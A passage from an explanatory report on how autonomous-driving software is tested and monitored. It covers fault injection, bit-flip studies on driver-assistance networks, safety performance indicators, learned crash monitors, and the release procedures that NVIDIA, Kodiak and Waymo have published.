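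Adapting the tool to another driving system takes considerable work. Engineers need the source code to insert the injector, and they have to draw a network that matches the software's structure. If a new release only retrains a perception model, they can keep the network's structure but should refit its weights. If the release merges or removes modules, they have to draw a new network. The search takes less than three days, including simulation, so a company could run it on every release and look for newly critical frames. However, a rise from 68 to 80 critical frames would not mean 18% more crashes, because simulation does not measure how often these situations arise on the road.

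### How often hardware fails

Calculating a crash rate from hardware faults would require the frequency of the faults, which DriveFI does not estimate. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, a 2022 paper by Jha, Cui and colleagues from the same group, cites the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, which sets a design target of at most 10 residual failures per billion hours for the main chip at the highest safety level. Waymo's fleet drives about 3.9 million miles a week, or 260,000 hours at an average of 15 mph. With one such chip per car, a fleet of that size would have one residual failure about every seven years, and most failures would not coincide with a critical frame. If chips meet the standard, random hardware faults should be a small part of a fleet's risk. The limit does not cover software errors, which can corrupt the same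 values.

Field data on GPU errors are available from a supercomputer. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of error logs from a machine at Illinois with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. The memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware, which partly supports DriveFI's decision to assume that memory is protected and inject faults elsewhere. The least reliable part was a small processor that takes over some management tasks from the main computer, and over 99% of its errors left the GPU in a failed state.

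These rates don't transfer directly to cars, where heat and vibration are different. The logs also contain only errors that the GPU reported, so they can't show how common silent faults are. Those faults, which change an answer without triggering a report, are the most worrying hardware faults in DriveFI.

### Escape routes and other searches

The Illinois group later developed a broader measure of danger. The safety potential looks at stopping before the nearest object, but a driver might also steer into a free lane. Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism*, a 2024 paper, estimate how much each nearby vehicle restricts these escape routes:

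threat from one vehicle = (routes if it were absent − routes with all vehicles present) ÷ routes on an empty road

Suppose a car has 100 possible routes on an empty road, 40 in the current traffic, and 70 in the same traffic without one particular van. The van's threat score is (70 − 40) ÷ 100, or 0.3. The number of possible routes is actually unlimited, so the program measures the space the car could safely reach instead.

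The researchers simulated 4,810 dangerous situations, such as cut-ins and sudden slowdowns. The combined score for all vehicles gave an average warning of 3.69 seconds before a crash, compared with 0.83 seconds for time to collision. Time to collision gave no warning of cut-ins because it considers only vehicles already in the car's path. When the car ahead slowed down, time to collision gave a longer warning than the combined score, 3.30 seconds compared with 2.22.

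The overall advantage is probably smaller on a real road, because in this test the program knew the other vehicles' actual future paths. The study also defined warning time as the unbroken period of non-zero risk before a crash, which favours a measure that is rarely zero and does not penalise false alarms.

The group also trained a controller to brake or accelerate when the score rose, this time using predicted paths. Slides by Jha, Cui and colleagues (2024), *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, show crashes falling from 519 to 267 per 1,000 scenarios when a car cut in from behind, and from 170 to 3 when one cut in from ahead. In the slides, the group also proposes combining its tools, using the risk score to choose which scenes and vehicles to study and DriveFI to choose which faults to inject.

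Other researchers search for dangerous traffic instead of dangerous faults. Their tools include Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes, and VerifAI, a program that varies a scene's parameters to find failures (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026). In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi use a language model to add faults to Scenic programs. An engineer specifies the fault, its timing and its severity, and the model writes a test that runs the driving software on a real onboard computer connected to a simulated road.

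Yuan and Kurdahi trained the model by correcting its early attempts against tests that engineers had written by hand. On 200 new combinations of scene and fault, the share of generated tests that ran successfully rose from 55% to 89% for a driving system built from separate modules. They estimate that preparing tests for one type of fault takes 10 minutes instead of 12 hours. But total time for a campaign of 1,000 runs falls only by about half, because the runs take as long as before. The model also does not search for the most dangerous faults, so an engineer would still need something like DriveFI to choose them.

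The results match DriveFI's on where faults do the most harm. Bit flips in the control software caused the most failed drives, and bit flips in the perception software caused the fewest. A corrupted control command affects the car immediately, while later software can often compensate for a perception error.

### Driving systems built as one neural network

DriveFI's diagram depends on modules that pass named quantities to each other. Many newer systems instead use one neural network for perception, prediction and planning. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the network outputs a target speed and points for the car to drive through, and a conventional controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking.

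DriveFI's method would still work outside the neural network of such a system. Engineers could link the planned path, the controller's commands and the car's motion in a small Bayesian network, and take the positions of other road users from the simulator. This should be enough to find dangerous moments and control faults. But the system may have no list of objects from which to delete a pedestrian, and the Bayesian network would not represent the millions of values inside the neural network.

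Random faults can be harmful in these systems. In their 2022 paper, Jha and colleagues tested a neural network that plans a path from three cameras. Of 1,500 runs with a brief GPU fault, two ended in an accident and four took the car at least 2 metres off its normal path. With permanent faults, which corrupted every use of one type of instruction, 31 of 1,539 runs ended in an accident or a deviation of at least 2 metres. DriveAV had no hazards in 2,400 runs with brief GPU faults, but the 2022 paper used deliberately dangerous scenarios, so the type of software may not explain the difference.

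The same paper proposes a way to detect such faults while the vehicle is driving. Two copies of the software take turns processing camera frames, and the system raises an alarm if their commands differ too much. In the tests, the method caught 87% of the harmful GPU faults and raised no alarms in fault-free runs. It needs twice the memory but little extra processing, because each copy handles only half of the frames.

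Researchers can also imitate a perception failure without access to the network's internals. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records a network's commands on a clear road and replays them when there is an obstacle, so the car drives as if it had not seen the obstacle. This tests whether a separate safety system will intervene, but doesn't show what might cause the network to miss the obstacle.

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the closest equivalent to DriveFI for faults inside a neural network. They studied openpilot, driver-assistance software whose neural network predicts the car's path and the position of the vehicle ahead. Their program selects the 100 weights that most influence the accuracy of the path, then uses recorded drives to find which individual bit flips in those weights push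 the path furthest forward or sideways. During a simulated drive, it applies the chosen flips when the car is close behind another vehicle and gaining on it, or close to the edge of its lane.

Flipping two random bits had almost no effect, even at these moments. Flipping two carefully chosen bits led to unsafe following distances in 42% of runs and lane departures in 76%. With the same choice of bits but random timing, the figures were still 31% and 68%. The choice of bits therefore mattered more than the timing, at least in these four traffic scenarios.

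The high percentages are a poor guide to the risk of accidental failures, though they are more worrying as a guide to deliberate attacks. Zhao and colleagues note that a modern driver-assistance system has over 53 billion possible pairs of bits to flip, so radiation is very unlikely to hit a chosen pair. Standard error-correcting memory also detects two flipped bits in the same word, although it cannot repair them. The danger then depends on whether the car stops, reloads the network or keeps driving, and the simulations assume it keeps driving.

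Zhao and colleagues also tried their search on a later openpilot version with a redesigned network. In two scenarios, the chosen bit flips caused unsafe following distances in 35% of runs and lane departures in 50%. The search method worked on the new network too, but a list of dangerous bits applies only to the network that was searched, so engineers would have to repeat the search whenever a release changes the weights.

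## Checking safety assumptions on the road: performance indicators and learned monitors

Engineers run tests like DriveFI's before a car enters service. The decision to release it also depends on assumptions about real roads, which may be wrong or later stop being true. Companies set out these assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

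Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 7.5 metres before braking and 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres to stop. The argument that it will stop for pedestrians therefore relies on the assumption that its software detects them more than 30 metres away. Track tests may support this assumption, but low winter sun or a dirty lens could make it false on the road.

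Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and engineers have to change the car or the argument. A camera's 1% rate of missed pedestrians is not an indicator by itself, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the other sensors detect. Slides by Koopman (2021) give examples of indicators, such as how often a car enters a buffer zone around a pedestrian and how often several sensors fail together.

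The definition refines one in UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to develop. The standard centres on the safety case and has a chapter on indicators. Its third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, as Underwriters Laboratories explains, so two companies can follow it and use very different thresholds.

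### One indicator from claim to response

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of automated trucks that may drive on motorways but not in heavy snow. If heavy snow starts, the truck must stop safely. The safety case therefore includes the claim that the truck recognises heavy snow, and the indicator is the share of occasions when it fails to.

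To measure this, an operator needs another source of information about the snow. Suppose it uses roadside weather stations and sets the threshold at 1%. Over a winter, its trucks make 400 passes by stations that are reporting heavy snow, and fail to recognise the snow on 10 of them, or 2.5%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 10 or more failures would be below 1%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

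The operator then looks for the cause. Loba and colleagues suggest responses such as new sensors, tighter operating conditions or a different threshold. They expect some violations early in commercial service to lead only to a recalibration. Recalibrating is reasonable if the evidence shows the original threshold was wrong, but an operator could also raise a threshold just to stop an inconvenient warning.

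Some indicators only make sense for a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a distance that Waymo's fleet covers in about 16 weeks. If the true rate equals the allowance, the fleet still has a 26% chance of two or more incidents in those 16 weeks, so an operator that investigated after two would often be responding to chance. The chance of four or more is only 2%, but an operator that waited for four would miss a doubling of the rate 86% of the time over the same period.

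Often there is no independent measurement, such as a weather station's, to compare with. A car approaching a crosswalk cannot directly measure the chance that its software will miss a pedestrian. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, suggest substitutes such as the perception model's uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. These substitutes also need checking, since a model can report low uncertainty and still be wrong.

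### The Delft monitoring loop

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) designed a full loop from indicators to software updates. In this design, each car runs two or more driving systems side by side, and a program called Daruma, from the chipmaker NXP, compares their outputs and chooses which system controls the car. Disagreement between the systems is a warning sign, used because a car on the road has no record of the true positions of everything around it to check the systems' outputs against.

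The loop has five steps:

1. The car calculates the indicators, flags hazards and saves a short record of each.
2. It sends the records to a cloud service, which looks for patterns across the fleet.
3. Engineers convert a record into an OpenSCENARIO file, a standard format for describing traffic scenes to a simulator.
4. They replay the scene, find the cause and change the software.
5. They send the update to the fleet over the air, and the cars keep reporting.

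Selva Kumar built the first and third steps. The cloud service and the updates remained a design, so the thesis doesn't show that the loop makes a fleet safer. The converted scenes had a generic road because Daruma received no lane information. Engineers could replay the vehicles' movements but might not reproduce a hazard that depended on the lane layout.

Most of the indicators score how closely the driving systems agree, from 0 to 1. For the car's own position, the formula is

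score = 1 ÷ (1 + distance between the two estimates)

With distances in metres, the threshold of 0.6 allows the estimates to differ by about 67 centimetres. The program also flags the hazard of an unstable position when the variance of the last five scores exceeds 0.05. Suppose the estimates are 11 centimetres apart in three readings and 1.5 metres apart in two. This gives three scores of 0.9 and two of 0.4, with a variance of 0.075, so the program flags the hazard. If the estimates stayed 1.5 metres apart, the position score would fall below its threshold, but the variance would be zero and the program would not flag this hazard.

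The prototype used two research driving systems, LAV and TransFuser, in the CARLA simulator. Selva Kumar recorded one route in each of six simulated towns, with different rain and light, and replayed the recordings through the program. The routes totalled 8.24 kilometres and about 8 hours. The average of about 1 kilometre per hour suggests long stops or a simulator running slower than real time.

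Selva Kumar then watched the recordings and compared the hazards visible in them with those the program had flagged:

| Hazard | Counted by hand | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle too close behind | 73 | 69 | 4 | 6 |
| Car too close to the vehicle ahead | 25 | 18 | 7 | 10 |
| Unstable position | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |

The program found 104 of 119 hazards, or 87%. (The thesis reports 82%, the average of the rates for the three types.) Selva Kumar had tuned the thresholds by hand in the same simulated setup, so performance on new roads could be worse.

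The hand counts in the table include hazards that the driving systems perceived but that did not occur in the simulation. In the simulation, another vehicle came too close from behind only 57 times. Many of the extra cases arose because the perception software mistook stationary objects on the pavement, such as dustbins, for moving vehicles. The program raised 75 alarms for this hazard, so at most 57 (76%) can have been real, whereas the thesis reports 92% precision.

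Comparing two systems also fails when both make the same mistake. In one town, neither system detected a bicycle, so the comparison showed no disagreement. In another, the car hit an object and stopped, and most of the scores then became steady. None of the indicators counted collisions, and Selva Kumar found the crash by investigating why the scores were changing so little.

The thesis reports 650 threshold violations in total, about 79 per kilometre. Many occurred at red lights and on turns, where the two systems routinely planned different paths. No operator could investigate violations at that rate, so the thresholds would need much more work before a fleet could use them.

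### Learned monitors: EvoEye

Selva Kumar wrote the hazard rules by hand. Another approach is to train a model on both drives that ended in a crash and drives that did not. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) takes this approach for Baidu's Apollo, also in CARLA, and adds a search for crashes that the model fails to predict.

The monitor reads four kinds of message inside Apollo: the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path, and the steering, throttle and brake commands. A small neural network summarises each kind, and another combines the summaries into a description of the current moment. A further network processes the last ten descriptions and scores the risk of a collision within three seconds. The training labels come from the simulator, which records every collision, so they do not depend on what Apollo perceived. The monitor takes about 6 milliseconds to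 produce each score on an ordinary processor.

The search starts from a scenario that the researchers have already simulated. The program either changes it slightly or draws a completely new one. It favours slight changes where the monitor's errors are large or uneven and where the program has tried few similar scenarios. It retrains the monitor after every ten new simulations and stops after five such rounds.

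Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor in two situations. Apollo either drives on a motorway among six vehicles that cut in or brake suddenly, or crosses a junction where five vehicles turn or cross its path. They compared the monitor with time to collision; Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances; and SelfOracle, which looks for unfamiliar camera images. They set each monitor to raise false alarms in about 5% of safe frames, and counted a frame as unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds.

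| Monitor | Motorway: unsafe frames caught | Motorway: alarms that were correct | Junction: unsafe frames caught | Junction: alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 12.9% | 21.6% | 32.5% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 15.9% | 26.9% | 37.0% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 49.6% |
| EvoEye before the search | 47.0% | 20.4% | 76.3% | 56.3% |
| EvoEye after the search | 53.9% | 23.5% | 77.6% | 55.8% |

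Most of EvoEye's advantage comes from the trained monitor rather than the search. On the motorway, retraining on randomly chosen scenarios raised the share of unsafe frames caught from 47.0% to 51.2%, more than half the gain from the targeted search. The motorway results are uncertain because the test set had only 25 crashes and the initial monitor's score varied considerably between training runs.

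The search was more useful for crashes that the initial monitor had missed. In these motorway crashes, the share of unsafe frames caught rose from 25% to 40%. Some improvement was likely after any retraining, since the researchers had selected crashes where the initial monitor failed. But retraining with random scenarios raised the share only to 29%, so the targeted search did help.

When the monitor gave at least three warnings in a row before a crash, the warnings came an average of 2.3 seconds before it on the motorway and 2.5 seconds before it at the junction. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 3 seconds to stop. After 2.3 seconds of braking, it would still be moving at 3.5 metres per second, but a collision would be much less severe.

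### False alarms across a fleet

A monitor that does well in such tests can produce almost nothing but false alarms on real roads, because crashes are much rarer there. In EvoEye's motorway test, 2.7% of frames came within three seconds of a crash, whereas the share on real roads is tiny.

Imagine a much better monitor that makes one judgement per mile. It catches 90% of crashes and raises a false alarm in only one safe mile out of 1,000. Suppose there are two crashes per million miles, close to the human rate of reported crashes in the RAND study. The share of alarms that are real is

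d × r ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where d is the detection rate (0.9), r is the crash rate per mile (0.000002) and f is the false-alarm rate (0.001). The result is 0.18%, or about one alarm in 560.

At Waymo's 3.9 million miles a week, a fleet would have about 8 crashes a week. The monitor would catch 7 of them and raise 3,900 false alarms. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Saving a few seconds of sensor data 3,900 times takes few resources, and reviewers can check a sample. Braking hard 3,900 times for no reason would create a new hazard for the drivers behind.

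The number of alarms would also be a poor safety indicator. If the crash rate doubled, the monitor would catch 14 crashes instead of 7, and weekly alarms would rise from about 3,907 to 3,914. Random variation would typically change that total by about 60. A 10% change in the false-alarm rate, perhaps because of rain or a new perception model, would change it by about 390.

For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only about 1.8 false alarms per million miles. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low takes about 1.7 million miles without a false alarm. EvoEye's motorway test set contains roughly 46 minutes of driving, based on the frame rate implied by its 59 unsafe frames for each three-second period before a crash.

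Those figures work out to about 20 frames per second, or 72,000 an hour. If 5% of safe frames set off an alarm, an uneventful hour would contain 3,600 alarm frames. Quiet roads might produce fewer, because Cheng and colleagues chose the setting using safe runs of difficult scenarios. An operator could remove brief false alarms by responding only after ten warnings in a row, but with that rule the monitor caught 35% of motorway crashes, compared with 81% when one warning was enough.

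### When the measuring instrument changes

Most of these indicators depend on the same sensors and software they are meant to check. When an operator replaces a camera or retrains a perception model, these indicators can change even if the car is no more dangerous.

Return to the claim that the car detects pedestrians more than 30 metres away. Suppose the indicator is the share of detected pedestrians that the software first registers at 30 metres or less. An update then improves the perception model, and the fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians with each version:

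| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Detected beyond 30 metres | 9,800 | 9,820 |
| Detected at 30 metres or less | 100 | 140 |
| Never detected | 100 | 40 |
| Indicator: late detections as a share of all detections | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Late or missed, as a share of all pedestrians | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The new model is better, but the indicator gets worse. The old model's detection log omitted the 100 pedestrians it never detected. The new model detects 60 of them, mostly late, and the late detections worsen the indicator. For the same reason, a worse model could improve the indicator by missing difficult pedestrians altogether.

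The Delft prototype has a similar weakness. TransFuser cannot detect vehicles behind the car but LAV can, so their object counts differ. The rule for spotting a vehicle too close behind relies partly on that difference. If engineers gave TransFuser a rear camera, the counts would match more often and the program could stop flagging this hazard, even if just as many vehicles were following too closely. Selva Kumar warns that a different driving system may need new thresholds, but this change would require a new rule.

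Learned monitors have the same problem. EvoEye's monitor, for example, depends on messages from Apollo's modules, and a new perception model could change those messages and shift the false-alarm rate. Engineers would need to recheck the alarm setting and perhaps retrain the monitor. Adjusting the setting or retraining the monitor would make later alarm counts no longer comparable with earlier ones.

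One remedy is independent ground truth, a record of events that does not come from the software under test. People can label a sample of raw camera and lidar recordings, or a few cars can carry an extra reference sensor. The sample must include stretches where the software reported nothing, because that is where the missed pedestrians are. However, labelling is slow, and people cannot label a pedestrian who does not appear in any recording.

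Operators can also run the old and new models on the same logs, so that any difference in the results comes from the models and not from the streets, weather or pedestrians. Reviewers can concentrate on the cases where the two models disagree, such as the 60 pedestrians that only the new model detected, but they still need an independent sample to find pedestrians that both missed. The comparison works well for perception but less well for driving decisions, because the recording doesn't contain how the driver behind would have reacted if the new software had braked earlier. Release tests therefore also need simulation and new driving.

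Old logs are of little use for evaluating a new sensor because they contain no data from it. The operator can fit both the old and new sensors to some cars for a few months, or run old and new vehicles on the same streets in the same weeks. A car with several driving systems, as in the Delft design, can also run a new system in the background while a proven one drives.

Such an overlap gives the operator a new baseline. If the same drives produce an indicator of 1.0% with the old equipment and 1.4% with the new, a jump to 1.4% on the day of the change is expected. The operator would need to investigate a later rise to 2% with the same equipment and software, because dirty sensors, different streets or worse weather could have caused it.

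## Testing each software release: the NVIDIA, Kodiak and Waymo procedures

When a developer finishes a new release, it has driven few public miles or none. The developer has to judge it from simulation, test drives and the record of earlier versions, sometimes in a hurry because the update fixes a known hazard. In *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, a thesis supported by Volvo Cars, Nouri (2026) explains that frequent updates let engineers respond quickly to incidents, but each update needs safety work that slows them down. NVIDIA, Waymo and the driverless-truck company Kodiak have each published an account of how they do this work.

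### One requirement in NVIDIA's framework

*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) describes the datasets, simulators and procedures that NVIDIA uses, some of which it sells to other developers. The main example is a requirement for advanced driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. When the car crosses an intersection without a protected right of way, it must avoid collisions that could seriously injure someone. The example target allows one traffic conflict per 20,000 hours of driving, counting only conflicts that the people involved could not generally control.

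Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without such a conflict, by the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 25 days. The mix of roads has to match where customers will drive, since extra motorway hours don't measure safety at intersections. Even a system with half the permitted conflict rate has only a 22% chance of driving 60,000 hours without a conflict, and a single conflict raises the required total to about 95,000 hours.

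Software and human labellers then mark the vehicles, lanes and weather in the recordings. Because the requirement concerns intersections, engineers select those scenes and simulate only them, which can reduce the amount of simulation by orders of magnitude. But any intersection the selection misses goes untested, while its hours still count toward the total. If it misses one in five intersections, and those are as risky as the rest, 60,000 hours without a conflict support a limit of only one conflict per 16,000 hours. Topan and colleagues therefore want developers to measure each automated tool's errors and include them in the final calculation.

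NVIDIA's NuRec software rebuilds each recorded scene in three dimensions, so a new release can take a different path from the recorded one and still receive realistic camera images. The other simulated vehicles respond to its movements. For a simpler fault, such as braking for a non-existent obstacle, replaying the original recording is enough and takes far less computing. Engineers also alter scenes, for example by delaying a crossing car or adding a van that blocks the view. These variants cover rare dangers, but not at the rate they occur on real roads, so they can't add to the 60,000 hours.

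Finally, an analysis program flags simulated collisions likely to cause severe injury, and people review the flags. The program counts collisions, but the target is a number of conflicts. If another driver swerves out of the way just in time, the program records nothing, although the event might well count as a conflict. A developer would have to resolve this mismatch before using the result. Safety engineers then check the uncertainty in the measured rate and whether the failures mainly affect one group of road users. If the rate is too high, the developer can improve the software or restrict where it operates. For the next release, engineers replace the driving software and keep the rest of the test system.

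### Kodiak's risk model and BreakPoint

Kodiak estimates crash rates with probabilistic risk assessment, a technique used heavily in human spaceflight and nuclear power (Smith, 2024, *Estimating Safety Risk in Autonomous Trucking using Scenario-Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). For each driving scenario, the company estimates exposure, the probability of a collision and the collision's severity, the same three factors Op den Camp and de Gelder use. It compares the resulting crash rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions.

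In *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, Smith adds that missing evidence raises the truck's estimated risk. A simple version of this method assumes at first that every collision probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n encounters without a collision, the estimated probability is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is 1% after 98 encounters and 0.1% after 998. The estimate for an untested scenario is 50%, which shows engineers where testing is needed. Kodiak has not published its starting assumptions.

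The model can only include scenarios that someone has thought of, so Kodiak built BreakPoint to find others. In simulation, BreakPoint adds errors to the signals that pass through the driving software, varies them over time, and searches for patterns that lead the truck towards a collision. DriveFI usually corrupts one value for one camera frame, whereas perception errors on the road can last and change, as when an estimate of another vehicle's speed drifts for several seconds. BreakPoint's errors are closer to these. A developer can run the search in minutes to check whether a new feature has introduced another way to fail.

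Smith describes a case in which BreakPoint found that Kodiak's perception software could misjudge the speed of a stalled vehicle on the industrial routes the trucks drive. The company estimated that the situation would come up less than once in tens of thousands of miles. If it occurred once every 50,000 miles and led to a collision one time in 100, it would add one expected collision per 5 million miles to the risk model. Engineers can compare that with other risks to decide what to fix first.

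The likelihood is the hardest number to get right, because a search for harmful error patterns does not show how often they occur on the road. If perception overestimates a stalled vehicle's speed in 10% of frames and the errors are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 1 in 10 billion. If low sun causes all ten, the probability could be close to 1 in 10. Smith reports that BreakPoint estimates the risk of each failure it finds, but does not explain how it handles this problem.

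### Waymo's criteria and who decides

Waymo's account focuses more on the decision to release software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo applies them before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle types. This leaves Waymo to judge which updates are relevant to safety.

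Some criteria concern how the car drives. Waymo tests collision avoidance in set scenarios, for example, and simulates whole deployments. Others concern whether engineers have finished required work, such as verification. Four of the twelve show the range:

| Subject | What Waymo examines | What approval requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that could cause serious injury | Driving in each type of conflict, whether Waymo's car starts it or responds to it | Sufficient skill and test coverage in the important types |
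| Software bugs | The worst plausible result of each bug found on the road or in simulation | A decision on every bug in scope |
| Remaining risks | Likelihood and severity of harm where the car may not behave as intended | Review and approval of each risk above "very low", within time limits |
| Safety in service | New sources of harm after launch | Continuous monitoring, with the option to suspend service |

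The evidence comes from testing the new release and from operating earlier versions whose behaviour is still relevant. Waymo also compares each release with the previous one, using measures it can collect often, to confirm that a change had the intended effect. It calls these "hillclimbing" metrics and treats them as background information, not as criteria.

Each test method has an owner, who proposes a target before the evaluation begins and later reports the results. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. No formula combines the twelve results, and none of the criteria automatically outranks the others. Still, Favaro and colleagues confirm that single events have blocked one or more deployments and restricted others already in service.

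The board also decides how to introduce a release. It can exclude denser fog, install the software on part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. Suppose Waymo put a release on 5% of its fleet for a week, or about 195,000 miles at its recent pace. An unnoticed fault that caused one crash per million miles would be expected to cause about 0.2 crashes that week, compared with 3.9 if the whole fleet ran the release. The limited start reduces harm but can detect only gross faults, because a week without crashes would rule out only rates above about 15 per million miles, roughly eight times the human rate of reported crashes in the RAND study.

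### Searching fleet logs for similar scenes

All three procedures need examples of difficult situations, and fleets record far more video than people can watch. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes models called "Critics", which the company trains to scan driving logs for problem scenes and build evaluation sets. NVIDIA's framework includes a search tool based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a video clip or a sentence. The network is trained to give related items similar lists. An engineer can type "slows for a pedestrian at a green light", and the program returns the clips whose numbers are closest to those of the sentence.

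*TraVEL* (Chen, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models rely too much on scenery when comparing driving clips. One gave a similarity of 0.42 to two daytime clips in which the car turned in opposite directions, but only 0.12 to a day clip and a night clip of the same left turn. The team, from Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory and Purdue University, retrained the model in two stages, first to match clips with written descriptions, then to give similar embeddings to clips in which the car moved in a similar way. The finished system needs only video as input.

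The test used 1,715 clips of eight seconds each. For each description, the researchers checked where the model ranked the clip it belonged to:

| Model | Right clip first | Right clip in top 10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.1% | 0.6% | 858 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed (8B) before retraining | 1.6% | 7.8% | 264 |
| Cosmos-Embed1, from NVIDIA | 2.4% | 14.8% | 106 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed (8B) with TraVEL | 10.1% | 39.8% | 17 |

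This measure is strict because several clips may fit a description equally well. The researchers cut up to three overlapping clips from each recording, so some answers counted as wrong may show nearly the same event. However, a rank of 17 is in the top 1% of the test set, and the top 1% of a million clips is 10,000.

Chen and colleagues also searched for simple movements and scored the rankings from 0 to 100%, where 100% means every matching clip ranked above all the others. The scores were 89% for a car that remains stopped, 20% for a lane change to the right and 7% for a slight move to the right within the lane. An engineer looking for late lane changes would still have to go through many wrong clips.

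Combining learned search with fixed rules can help. *Why Braking?* (2025) describes a system that tags recorded events by rule, then has a language model write a description of each one. Engineers can filter by exact tags or look for similar descriptions. People still have to check the results. *RefAV* (2025) describes such a review of clips for a public collection of 10,000 plain-language driving queries. Even carefully checked results can't provide an incident rate, because the search selects clips that resemble a known problem.

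### Turning one failure into regression tests

A regression test checks that a fault has not returned after a software change. Replaying only the original failure is a weak test, since the fix may work only in that exact scene. Engineers also need variants with other weather, speeds or positions, and each variant has to fail on the old release for the same reason as the original. Otherwise, a pass on the new release does not show that the fix works.

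*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this for failures found in simulation. A language model examines a failure and proposes a cause, such as the planner not avoiding a vehicle standing in the car's path, then suggests variants of the scenario that keep this cause. Ordinary code converts the suggestions into simulator files, the driving software Autoware runs them, and people judge whether the same thing went wrong. In one case, a language model given only the fact that a collision had occurred produced a scene in which the car ran a red light instead. When the cause was also given, the new scene reproduced the collision.

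Across six language models, specifying the cause raised the share of variants that clearly reproduced the original failure by 6.7 percentage points, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The gain was 10.6 points when borderline variants were included (p = 0.01). The benefit is modest, and the method still depends on manual review.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

Running every test after each update takes longer as tests accumulate. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, propose a method called CRISP that uses test results from before an update to order the tests run after it. If a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead and never came closer than 25 metres, it passed with a margin of 5 metres. CRISP runs the tests with the smallest margins first.

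CRISP can also skip tests when several vehicle models have had similar margins in the same scenario. It runs only the model with the smallest margin and applies the result to the others. On a simulated stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway, the margins of seven vehicles differed by less than 1, so one vehicle could represent them all.

Bombarda and colleagues tried this on simulated cruise control and lane keeping, using 22 road scenarios and seven vehicles ranging from city cars to a pickup truck. The original software passed all 224 tests. They then created five updates that caused failures, and compared CRISP with random order and with AP-DISC, an earlier method that starts with tests in which the output signals jump abruptly.

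| Update | Failing tests | Tests run to find the first failure: CRISP | AP-DISC | Random order | Failures missed with maximum skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control limited to 10% of braking force | 46 of 133 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 15% |
| Shorter following distance and weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 9 | 3 | 2.8 | 4% |
| Lane keeping limited to 10% of steering | 33 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 | 18% |
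| Lane keeping plans fewer steps ahead | 25 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 68% |
| Lane keeping reacts less to coming bends | 7 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 13.2 | 0% |

AP-DISC found the first failure sooner on average, while CRISP moved the failing tests as a whole closer to the front. CRISP did worst on the second update, which changed the distance the car was meant to keep and so made the old margins a poor guide to the new behaviour.

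With maximum skipping, CRISP saved between 26% and 30% of the testing time, but these figures call for some caution. Running one vehicle instead of seven in every scenario should save about 86%. The 59 hours that Bombarda and colleagues give for the full set of tests also seems to be the total for all five updates, each of which took about 15 or 9.5 hours.

All five updates were harmful, so the experiment measures how quickly engineers can reject a bad release. Running the tests in a better order saves no time on a good release, because engineers must run every test before they approve it. Only skipping tests makes approval faster, but in the fourth update skipping missed 17 of the 25 failures. A company could skip tests while developers are still changing the code and run the full set before the final decision.

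### Simulation and the road

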